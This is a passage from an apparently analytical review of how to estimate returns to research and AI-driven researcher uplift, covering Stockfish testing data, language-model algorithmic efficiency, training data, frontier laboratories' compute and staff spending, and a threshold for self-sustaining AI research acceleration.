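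### Trends too smooth to separate

Erdil and colleagues also fitted a version of the research production function that allows for random fluctuations to the American productivity data. Their best estimates are λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5. The ratio r = λ/β is about 0.25, with a standard error of only 0.06 assuming λ is positive.

The ratio can be estimated much more precisely than λ and β individually because research effort and productivity both grew smoothly, and steady growth provides information only about the ratio. The two series have a correlation of 0.974, so by the paper's rule of thumb, 67 years of data are equivalent to only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately.

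The fit cannot rule out λ = 0, which would mean research effort has no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes growth in the number of researchers drove American productivity must believe it for other reasons. They think this strengthens an earlier criticism by Guzey and others that Bloom and colleagues' findings change under other reasonable measures of research, especially for Moore's law. That seems fair, but failing to find an effect with only three observations' worth of information is very weak evidence that there is none. We have other good reasons to think research matters, particularly in a field like semiconductors, where improvements happen only if someone develops them.

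The measure of output can be just as uncertain. Erdil and colleagues cite two estimates of how fast Chinese productivity grew after 1978, one of 3.6% a year and the other close to zero. They differ partly because the figures for Chinese output are disputed. On the second estimate, China's returns to research would be about zero regardless of what its researchers did. Analysts also have to infer algorithmic efficiency, so it is uncertain in the same way.

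### Stockfish

Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has much better records. Its developers test proposed code changes on a shared platform called Fishtest, which logs how many tests it completes each day. Erdil and colleagues use this daily count to measure effort, and 255 measurements of the program's strength from 2013 to 2024 to measure progress.

Chess players measure strength in Elo points, which the paper converts into efficiency using the Stockfish project's measurements of how much stronger the program gets with more computing time. By this conversion, doubling the time adds about 99 points, so a version that is 99 points stronger with the same computing time counts as twice as efficient.

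The fit gives λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.07. Doubling the number of tests in a year increases that year's improvement by about 31%, and each doubling of efficiency reduces the growth from a given number of tests by about 28%. The estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so r is probably below 1 but could be above it.

Unlike the economy-wide data, the Stockfish data show some effect of effort on progress (p = 0.004). Testing on Fishtest did not follow the same smooth curve as the program's efficiency, so λ and β are easier to estimate separately. When the model was fitted to the first 80% of the data and used to predict the rest, the version in which effort matters made the remaining data about 16 times as likely as the version in which it doesn't. This is evidence that effort matters, but it is modest for one of the best-documented software projects.

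Dividing growth in efficiency by growth in testing would badly overestimate r here. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and testing grew 23%, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. At the fitted values, 23% growth in testing would sustain only about 19% growth in efficiency. Because λ is so low and testing grew so slowly, a small gap between actual and sustainable growth would take nearly eight years to halve. An analyst who used 2.4 as the baseline would expect far too much progress from ordinary inputs and could miss a large contribution from AI.

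Part of the excess growth came from a single jump in efficiency in 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network. The fitted model treats the jump as rare good luck, while simple division attributes it to testing. Neither is quite right, because neural networks came out of a research field far larger than computer chess, and Fishtest has no record of that work.

Such spillovers do little to weaken Bloom and colleagues' argument that research productivity fell, because outside ideas make research look more productive. But the same spillovers can inflate estimates of AI's contribution. If ideas from outside a laboratory start to arrive faster, the laboratory makes more progress than its own staff and compute can explain, and the formula counts the surplus as researcher uplift.

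The Stockfish estimate has two further problems. First, Fishtest counts experiments rather than people, so the 0.83 is not a return to labour, and it includes whatever the programmers contributed, to the extent that their work grew along with the testing. Second, people may run more tests when they expect progress, for example just after a promising new idea, in which case some of the apparent effect of testing is the effect of the idea. Economists usually deal with this by looking for an outside event that affects progress only by changing effort. Erdil and colleagues did not find a suitable one, and they accept that better controls could overturn the result.

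### Four other kinds of software

For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. In computer vision, the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 9 months between 2012 and 2022. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the number of trials needed halved every 11 months from 2015 to 2019. SAT solvers, which work out whether a logical formula can be true, doubled in efficiency every two years. Programs for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, took six years to double. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by counting the different authors publishing on each subject.

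With one observation per field, no statistical method can estimate λ and β from the data alone. The analysis therefore starts from a very broad range of possible values, with a 90% interval for r from about 0.03 to 37, and uses the one observation to narrow it.

| Field | Measure of effort | r by simple division | Fitted r | Uncertainty of the fitted r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Research spending divided by wages | 5.1 | – | – |
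| American economy | Research spending divided by wages | 0.27 | 0.25 | standard error 0.06, if λ is positive |
| Stockfish | Tests per day | 2.4 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | Publishing authors | 1.45 | 1.44 | 90% interval 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Publishing authors | 1.66 | 1.58 | 90% interval 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | Publishing authors | 4.17 | 3.54 | 90% interval 1.28 to 6.90 |
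| Linear programming | Publishing authors | 1.51 | 1.08 | 90% interval 0.25 to 3.10 |

Epoch AI notes in its summary that all four medians for these fields exceed 1, but calls the finding statistically insignificant. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's result for SAT solvers, where the whole 90% interval lies above 1. But the SAT figure is also the least reliable of the four. Its two-year doubling time comes from combining the usual doubling time of Moore's law with a remark in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. Epoch seems right to give more weight to Stockfish.

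The intervals for λ are even wider. For computer vision the median is 1.41, but the 90% interval runs from 0.29 to 6.0. A sudden doubling of effort would speed up progress by about a fifth at the bottom of that range and by an implausible factor of 64 at the top. These estimates are too imprecise to give an analyst the λ needed to interpret an acceleration.

The computer vision estimate comes closest to the definition of algorithmic efficiency in AI, because it concerns the compute needed for training. The figures imply that the number of authors almost doubled each year. But the calculation leaves out experiment compute, so 1.44 is too high if that compute grew faster than the number of authors.

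Accounting for faster computers could substantially lower the estimate of r for linear programming. By the paper's figures, efficiency grew about 11% a year and the number of authors about 7%. Suppose each author's computing power also grew 35% a year, in line with Moore's law, and compute has the weight of 0.45 that Greenblatt proposed for AI research. Effort would then have grown about 23% a year, and dividing efficiency growth by effort growth would give an r of about 0.5 instead of 1.5. That weight is probably too high for a field that depends so much on mathematics, but even a much smaller one would bring r below 1. Epoch AI similarly notes that software and hardware have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because faster machines let people try more complicated algorithms.

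### Compute and computer scientists since the 1970s

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, include both inputs from the start, with data on the United States over about five decades. They use a Cobb-Douglas function:

output = constant × compute^0.2 × researchers^0.8

Compute is the country's total stock of computing power, calculated from official figures for investment and depreciation and from the falling price of computation. Researchers are everyone the census classes as a computer systems analyst or computer scientist. The exponents come from industry accounts rather than the history of AI. Pay makes up about 80% of the value added by American research and development firms, and under competitive markets that share should equal the exponent on labour.

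Their main result is that an exponent of 0.2 would explain why computing power doubled about every two years while papers and patents on AI doubled only about every ten. With that exponent, output doubles once for every five doublings of compute. Compute alone then accounts for all the growth in output, although the number of computer scientists also rose. With that rise included, the formula predicts somewhat faster growth. The model still follows the long-run trends fairly well, explaining between 66% and 93% of the variation in the measures of output. But almost any two series that rise steadily for decades will fit each other well, and some of these series have as few as nine observations.

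The model has no term for ideas getting harder to find, so it assumes that a given combination of compute and researchers always produces the same output. This assumption works tolerably well for papers and patents, and Fort and colleagues reached a similar result for patents in the wider economy. Bloom and colleagues found the opposite because they asked how much research it takes to sustain a given percentage rate of improvement. A field can publish the same number of papers per researcher for decades while each paper improves its technology by a smaller percentage.

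Benchmarks fit the model less well. An index that Douglas and Verstyuk built from thousands of AI tests has doubled every two and a half to three years, far faster than the long-run rate for papers. They plausibly suggest that this is because AI's share of all computing has been growing, while their model assumes it is constant. The revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rose from the equivalent of 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. Over the same years, the compute used to train prominent models doubled about every six months. If all the compute available for AI had grown that fast, an exponent of 0.2 would make output double every two and a half years, close to the index's rate. An unmeasured change in compute could therefore explain the faster progress without any research by AI.

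But that compute includes training runs as well as experiments, so 0.2 is not an estimate of how much experiments contribute to software progress. It is also a poor guide to frontier AI companies, where compute is a much larger share of spending than at an ordinary research firm. Using it would overstate AI's contribution whenever compute growth speeds up. In the hypothetical laboratory whose experiment compute began to grow sixfold a year, an analyst using these weights would eventually report researcher uplift growing 1.19-fold a year, even though AI contributed nothing.

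## From LSTMs to transformers: efficiency gains that depend on training scale

The uplift formula starts from g_A, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. For language models, published central estimates range from less than twofold to twentyfold a year. A constant error in g_A would largely cancel out if r came from the same measure, but experiments since 2025 suggest the error varies with how fast companies scale up training compute. A company that merely trains larger models could therefore appear to have sped up its research.

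### Estimating efficiency from released models

The most direct method is to pick a level of capability and measure how much less training compute later models need to reach it. Developers of the best models rarely publish their compute, so these comparisons often use only a handful of models and can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that a fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, in a year. A 2025 analysis by Scher, listed by Epoch AI, used this method and gave a best guess of twentyfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

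Fitting one formula to many models at once makes better use of the data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Their measure of performance was loss, a model's average error when it predicts the next word of a text. Slightly simplified, the formula is:

loss = a / (N·e^(nt))^x + b / (D·e^(dt))^y

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), D is the amount of training text, and t is time in years. A model trained a year later behaves as if it had e^n times as many parameters and e^d times as much text. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so efficiency grows at a rate of g_A = n + d. In the fit, the compute needed for a given loss halves about every eight months, so efficiency nearly triples each year. The 95% interval for the halving time is roughly 5 to 14 months,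 equivalent to efficiency growth of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. Epoch AI reports that a recalculation with updated data widened the growth range to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

This figure covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For the whole of training, including the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason, Cunningham and colleagues list 3.5-fold a year, from a 2025 paper by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and tenfold, from Epoch AI. The scope of the first estimate is uncertain, because Epoch AI classes it as mostly about pretraining and gives it as threefold. The tenfold figure is largely a judgement, because companies publish so little about compute for the later stages. As a simple check, Epoch AI compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. It used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better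 on a standard test of knowledge, which suggests progress of two- to fivefold a year.

The statistical method also assumes that everyone who trains a model in a given year has equally good software. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this assumption can bias the estimate in either direction. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes the methods' gains to data and underestimates progress. If they use less data because they are already ahead, it overestimates progress. The exponent on data is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 in the 2024 fit. Taken at face value, this gap means the fit overstates the growth rate ninefold, so an estimate of threefold progress a year would fall to about 13%. Whitfill calls this very much a first pass, since the two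 exponents could differ for many other reasons. The 13% figure is also hard to reconcile with the gpt-oss comparison.

### Taking the innovations out again

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) put the total gain implied by the 2024 estimate at about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the innovations behind it. They trained a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

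| Change | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function, the non-linear step inside each layer (GeLU to SwiGLU) | 1.17× |
| Newer way of encoding word order (sinusoidal to rotary) | 1.44× |
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main step instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Simpler formula for that rescaling (layer normalisation to RMSNorm) | 1.09× |
| Different schedule for the size of training steps | under 1.05× |
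| Better rule for adjusting the parameters (SGD to AdamW) | 1.67× |

These modest gains also do not multiply. Reverting four components together, to approximate a transformer from 2017, reduced efficiency by a factor of 1.33, whereas multiplying their separate effects gives 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that old components work badly in a new design, much as a Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T.

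The other comparison was with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the standard architecture for language before 2017. An LSTM processes text one word at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a transformer can compare all the words in a passage directly. At the smallest scale, the modern transformer, with all the other improvements included, was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Adding published estimates for innovations that the experiments left out brings the total to about 76-fold, which is about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

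Most of the shortfall disappears at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to about 20 million, and fitted a curve to each. Loss above the minimum that any model could reach scaled as compute to the power −0.093 for the modern transformer, −0.089 for the 2017-style transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. The two transformers have almost the same slope, so the later tweaks shift the curve by a constant factor, while the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. That advantage reached 29-fold within the range of the experiments, and extrapolating the fitted curves gives about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017.

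The gain from better balancing parameters and training text also grows with scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend extra compute mainly on more parameters. In 2022, the DeepMind team that built Chinchilla found that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion. Following OpenAI's advice wasted little compute at the scales OpenAI had tested and more at larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas instead of measuring it, and they assumed that developers had followed the earlier advice.

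At the compute used to train prominent models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 arithmetic operations, the current version of the paper gives a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. The change from LSTMs to early transformers contributes 352-fold, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where multipliers add, the architecture change accounts for 72% of the total. Together with the Chinchilla correction, which also depends on scale, it accounts for 88%. The original version extended the estimate to 2025 compute, where MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the paper, put the combined share at 91%.

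Progress was much slower at small scale. With 10^16 operations, efficiency improved only about 20-fold over eleven years, or 1.3-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold a year at the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues quote the paper's contrast as 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the paper's original version for a similar comparison: efficiency doubled every 7 months along the frontier, but every 13 months with compute fixed at 10^18 operations. Nearly all of the slower progress came from the switch to transformers.

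The direction of these results is more certain than their size. The LSTM experiments stop at around 10^17 operations, so the figures for 2023 extend the curves about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. If the gap between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves held fixed at 10^16 operations, the total would range from 485 to nearly 36,000. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. On the other hand, the paper treats mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought cites two studies in which that gain also grows with scale, reaching 7-fold at 10^22 operations in one and 20-fold at 10^20 in the other.

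### Progress without new research

The two slopes alone show how an old innovation can look like continuing research. Suppose that at some starting scale a transformer needs a tenth of the compute an LSTM needs for the same loss. Nobody changes either design after that, and companies just train larger transformers. The LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times the compute, to get the same proportional reduction in loss that the transformer gets from ten times the compute.

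| Transformer's training compute | Compute an LSTM needs to match it | Efficiency gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10× |
| 10 | 244 | 24× |
| 100 | 5,970 | 60× |
| 1,000 | 146,000 | 146× |

If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues use for prominent models, the measured gain rises about 1.7-fold a year. If companies began increasing training compute tenfold a year, the gain would rise 2.4-fold a year, so measured software progress would accelerate without any new ideas.

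In the invented laboratory, this can look like a large contribution from AI. Suppose that the laboratory's threefold yearly progress includes this 1.7-fold effect of scale. If growth in training compute speeds up from 4.1-fold to tenfold a year, measured progress rises to 4.2-fold. Researchers and experiment compute are growing as before, so the uplift formula gives 1.65-fold yearly growth in AI's help, although the true figure is zero. Conversely, if training compute stopped growing, measured progress would fall to about 1.7-fold, and the formula could fail to show a real and rapidly growing contribution from AI. This is a practical worry, since Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that capabilities had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

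The usual adjustment leaves training compute out of the inputs, which works only if better software multiplies the value of compute by the same factor at every scale. Otherwise, the estimate of r, the return to research effort, is also wrong. In this example, about half of the laboratory's measured growth came from scale, so r is about 0.63 instead of 1.25.

The size of the error depends on the reference architecture. Gundlach and colleagues follow a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers and find that their efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, over which the paper assumes a fixed twofold gain. In the table above, the compute needed for a fixed level of capability does not fall. The apparent growth comes from following the frontier to capability levels that nobody had reached with an LSTM.

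It is therefore unclear how much of this error the 2024 estimate contains. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks the estimate is largely an artefact of this kind. A commenter on the post objected that the data include many transformers of different sizes and dates, so the fit should show no progress after the switch if later models were no better than earlier ones of the same size. That is right in principle, but training compute rose over time, so the effects of compute and date are hard to separate. Ho and colleagues had tried versions of their formula with different or changing slopes, and these predicted held-out data almost as well as the version with a constant shift.

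Recent estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index take their slope from Llama models, which are transformers, so the switch from LSTMs has little effect on them. Newer innovations may also bring larger gains at larger scales, but Ho and colleagues, in the paper behind the index, did not have enough models across a wide range of compute to test this. Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning, the basis of reasoning models, probably does depend on scale. A model can learn from rewarded successes only if it sometimes succeeds at the task, and small models seldom do. But no one has measured how the gain grows with compute.

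Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because companies were scaling up, and that they might look for different ones if compute stopped growing. If so, forecasts based on the historical gains at fixed compute would understate what researchers, or AI systems, could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

### Data as a missing input

Better training data also raises algorithmic efficiency as this literature measures it. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that better data accounts for most of the recent gains. Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture as Llama 2 but performs far better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to larger datasets and to data chosen to match the skills that benchmarks test. He presents this as a judgement from experience and suggests testing it by training old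 and new recipes on both old and new data, with the same compute.

One early reader cited Gundlach and colleagues in support of Millidge's argument and later corrected the mistake. Their experiments kept the dataset fixed, so the results cannot show how much better data contributed. The 6.5-fold gap between their figure of 3,360 and the 22,000 they set out to explain is not an estimate of data's share either. Both figures are based on loss, and better data may improve a model's answers on benchmarks much more than its ability to predict Wikipedia text.

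Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran nearly the experiment that Millidge had proposed. They took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained the combinations with up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han describe the two effects as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But the newest combination is only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest, or 1.57-fold a year, while multiplying the separate gains would give 44, so the two seem to overlap a good deal when measured in compute.

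These models are tiny, which probably exaggerates the benefit of better data, because a small model has less capacity to spare for poor text than a large one. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter. The small scale also understates the benefit of the recipes, since many of their innovations keep very large training runs stable and would help little here. The experiment is good evidence that data matters, but its ratio of three to one may not hold for frontier models. The experiment also leaves out the expert-written examples and practice environments that companies now buy for the later stages of training.

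Those purchases are an input that the adjustment omits. The researcher count already includes a company's own staff who work on data, and experiment compute includes their tests, but neither includes outside experts or data suppliers. Millidge puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two data suppliers, at around $1 billion each, and Epoch AI says OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates of how much each company spends on data, let alone how fast that spending is growing.

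If purchases of data always grew at the same rate, the estimate of r would absorb their effect, but a sudden rise in that rate would distort the estimate of uplift. Suppose bought data makes up 15% of the invented laboratory's true research effort and has been tripling each year. If purchases start to grow tenfold a year, progress will eventually settle at about 3.7-fold a year, and an analyst who counts only researchers and experiment compute will report uplift growing 1.37-fold a year.

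Subtracting all data would be wrong too, because AI systems produce some of it. When a model writes practice problems or builds a training environment that a contractor would otherwise have built, that work is AI labour and belongs in the residual. An analyst would need to know how much of the data came from people, and companies do not publish that either.

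## Frontier laboratories from 2022 to 2025: how fast researchers and experiment compute grew

Besides g_A, the uplift formula requires growth rates for human researchers and experiment compute, and a weight for each. Frontier laboratories rarely publish these figures, so analysts have estimated them from staff databases, leaked budgets and the filings of the few publicly listed AI companies. These estimates usually give a return to research, r, of about 1 for language models. But plausible changes to the inputs give values of r from 0.8 to 2, and nobody has established that the weights stay fixed when researchers and compute grow at different rates.

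### Headcount and researchers

Total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues take this range from Epoch AI's records for 2023 to 2025 and from Whitfill and Wu's figures for OpenAI and Anthropic from 2022 to 2024. Whitfill and Wu's figures are estimates from PitchBook, a commercial database that gives roughly one headcount per company per year.

Headcount includes sales, customer support and administrative staff. Whitfill and Wu could not exclude them, so they assumed that research and engineering staff were a constant share of the total. That assumption is doubtful for the years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when the laboratories were becoming large software businesses.

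Suppose that 600 of a company's 1,000 employees do research, and a year later 1,200 of 2,500 do. Headcount has grown 2.5-fold, but the number of researchers has only doubled. An analyst who uses headcount subtracts too much human labour and underestimates the year's growth in researcher uplift by a factor of 1.25. The error would cancel if the research share of staff had been falling just as fast in the years used to estimate r.

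Even an accurate count of researchers would give a new graduate and a senior scientist the same weight. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish staff numbers by seniority and to separate researchers from engineers, so that analysts could treat these groups as different inputs.

### Compute outside final training runs

The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. According to press reports, the company spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" in its accounts. The figures come from documents that investors received in September 2024, so the final quarter was a projection. Epoch AI assumed that "multiple years" meant two, which would make 2024 research compute spending $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch added the two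 to get $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

The cost of the final training runs is inferred from the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, Epoch estimated that 40,000 to 100,000 chips ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives about $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of $5 billion. It is therefore much safer to conclude that most of the money went elsewhere than to rely on the usual figure of 10% for final runs.

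The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai reported their R&D compute spending in listing documents, but Denain and Wu estimated the cost of final training runs. They used the number of arithmetic operations needed to train each model, the rental price of chips and an assumption about how busy the chips were. MiniMax's Hailuo 02 model accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated final training costs, and its cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs fall from 23% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending to 12%.

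Figures from company filings are also somewhat uncertain. Z.ai's figure covers fees to outside suppliers but not the cost of its own hardware. For MiniMax, Denain and Wu give $141 million for the year to September 2025, while another Epoch AI dataset gives $142 million for January to September 2025 alone. Both can be right only if the company spent nothing from October to December 2024.

### From shares to growth rates

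These figures are snapshots, but the uplift formula requires growth rates. Only OpenAI has figures for two consecutive years. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's R&D compute spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. The final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5, so final runs may have taken a smaller share of spending in 2025. If they took a tenth of the total in both years, spending on everything else grew 1.8-fold. If they took a tenth in 2024 and nothing in 2025, it doubled. The uncertainty about final runs therefore hardly affects the growth rate for that year.

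The choice between R&D compute and total compute matters more. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies about $17 billion in 2025, up from just under $7 billion in 2024. Total compute spending grew about 2.5-fold while R&D compute spending grew 1.8-fold, presumably because serving customers took a larger share. The figures come from different sources, so the gap is only suggestive. But an analyst who used total compute would probably overstate the growth in experiment compute and therefore understate AI's contribution.

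Cunningham and colleagues use a still broader measure, the world's stock of AI chips, which grows about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier laboratories, so the laboratories' compute could grow at quite a different rate from the world total.

OpenAI's 1.8-fold rise in R&D spending understates the growth in computation because chips became cheaper. If each dollar bought 40% more computation in 2025 than in 2024, the company got about 2.5 times as much.

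### Spending shares

If laboratories minimise their costs, each input's weight equals its share of research spending. Epoch AI has collected enough data on three companies to calculate rough shares for 2025.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Staff | Compute's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | up to $2.9 billion | at least 59% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 75% |
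| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 72% |

The Anthropic row is the least reliable. It comes from a December 2025 press report of the company's "optimistic" projections, and the $2.9 billion is total expenses minus compute, so it includes rent and marketing as well as pay.

Later disclosures suggest that the total was too low. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operating loss for 2025 exceeded $8 billion, whereas the projections implied a loss of $5.2 billion. Part of the gap arises because the earlier figure left out depreciation. With revenue of $4.5 billion, expenses would have been at least $12.5 billion instead of $9.7 billion. If the missing $2.8 billion all went to staff, for example as shares, compute's share falls to about 42%. If it all went to research compute, the share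 rises to about 70%. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives a compute bill of $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, but that covers all compute, not just research.

These shares need two corrections. Compute's share of research spending should be higher because many of the staff do no research, but lower because R&D compute includes final training runs, which don't belong in the formula. Removing final runs, using Denain and Wu's estimates, leaves compute's share at about 70% for both Chinese companies.

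This evidence puts the weight on compute well above Greenblatt's proposed 0.45, except at the lowest reading of Anthropic's accounts. Either Greenblatt's weight is too low or laboratories are spending too little on people. A commenter on Forethought's note about compute bottlenecks suggests that they are underspending, and attributes this to history and culture.

The weight given to labour has a large effect on estimates of uplift. Suppose that research effort has grown 35% more than researchers and experiment compute can explain. To account for the gap, AI must have raised researchers' output 1.7-fold if labour has a weight of 0.55, and 2.5-fold if the weight is 0.33, because at a lower weight the same rise in output adds less to research effort.

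### The return to research for language models

Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates for three subfields of AI came up earlier, also calculated r from OpenAI's own inputs for 2022 to 2025. They used continuous growth rates of 1.3 for compute (3.7-fold a year), 0.85 for staff (2.3-fold) and 1.1 for algorithmic efficiency (threefold). Their weight on compute was 0.67, the average of two readings of OpenAI's 2024 budget. Research compute of $1 billion and salaries of $700 million give 0.59. Adding equity, removing people who do no research and counting a broader set of R&D costs gives about 0.75. The calculation is then:

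r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

This is the return to raising staff and compute together. If only staff grew, the return would be a third of that, or about 0.32.

The growth rate for compute comes from OpenAI's total spending in dollars, so it includes inference for customers and is not adjusted for falling prices. Correcting for either changes r, as do other reasonable choices.

| Version of the calculation | r |
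|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill's values | 0.96 |
| Weight of 0.45 on compute instead of 0.67 | 1.05 |
| Each dollar buys 40% more computation every year | 0.80 |
| The same price fall, but spending grows 1.8-fold a year, as OpenAI's R&D compute did in 2025 | 1.22 |
| Staff only, with compute left out | 1.29 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 2.00 |

Much of the earlier literature left out compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) measured research effort by the number of human researchers and found that software was probably improving faster than effort was growing. It treated limited compute as a separate obstacle. With OpenAI's figures, this omission alone raises r from just below 1 to well above it.

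The disagreement over g_A matters even more, at least for forecasts, because errors in g_A largely cancel in estimates of uplift but not in forecasts.

In their own, even simpler calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff, chips and algorithmic efficiency all triple each year, so r is 1 however staff and chips are weighted. Their efficiency figure covers the whole field from 2012 to 2023, but their staff figures cover a few companies from 2022 to 2025. If those companies' inputs were growing faster than the field's had been, the calculation divides the field's earlier efficiency growth by a later, faster rate of input growth, which makes r too low. Ho and Whitfill's version has a similar mismatch.

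### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues wanted r in order to find out whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration, which they define as speeding up even with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if the product of its three links exceeds 1:

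r × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of ln A) > 1

The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For the last link, Cunningham and colleagues use the slope of the ECI against the natural logarithm of training compute, about 6.5, and assume that better software raises capability exactly as much as more compute does. Doubling A therefore adds about 4.5 points. When r is 1, research effort has to double each time A doubles to keep progress from slowing. Each 4.5-point gain in capability must therefore at least double research effort, which is about 15% per point (1/6.5).

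To compare this with experience, the paper uses the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding tool Claude Code, and Claude Opus 4.8. It assumes that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start, and for the end it uses the fourfold uplift that Anthropic engineers reported in a survey. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

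The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. It also comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. It measures how much AI helps people with their own tasks, which are only part of research effort. The paper notes this limitation but does not quantify it. With a weight of 0.55 on labour, a fourfold uplift raises effort only 2.1-fold, or about 5% per point. With a weight of 0.33, the gain is about 3% per point.

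Other uncertainties favour acceleration. The threshold is inversely proportional to r, so if r were 2, it would be below 8%. The 9% gain per point is an average over more than a year, so the recent gain could be higher. If the first 10 points had raised uplift from 1 to 1.5 and the last 6 had raised it from 1.5 to 4, the recent gain would be about 16% per point. That is just over the threshold, but allowing for labour's weight would reduce it to about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, and don't rule out the loop becoming self-sustaining soon.

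The paper offers another way to estimate the gain per point, based on budgets. It treats AI labour as inference compute multiplied by quality. Older research on trading training compute for inference compute implies that one ECI point is worth 15–30% more inference compute. The gain in research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI. At 30%, a laboratory would need to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold, and at 15%, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. Laboratories have published almost nothing about this share, though it has recently been rising fast at OpenAI.

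Spending more on AI labour may also yield less than this method assumes. In a METR experiment that the paper describes, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than the gains from spending on people.

AI could fail this test even if it already multiplies researchers' output several times over, because failing means that progress would not keep accelerating if hiring and chip purchases stopped.

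### Two elasticities from the same data

So far the weights on labour and compute have been fixed, as in a Cobb-Douglas function. The faster-growing input loses weight if the elasticity of substitution is below 1 and gains weight if it is above 1.

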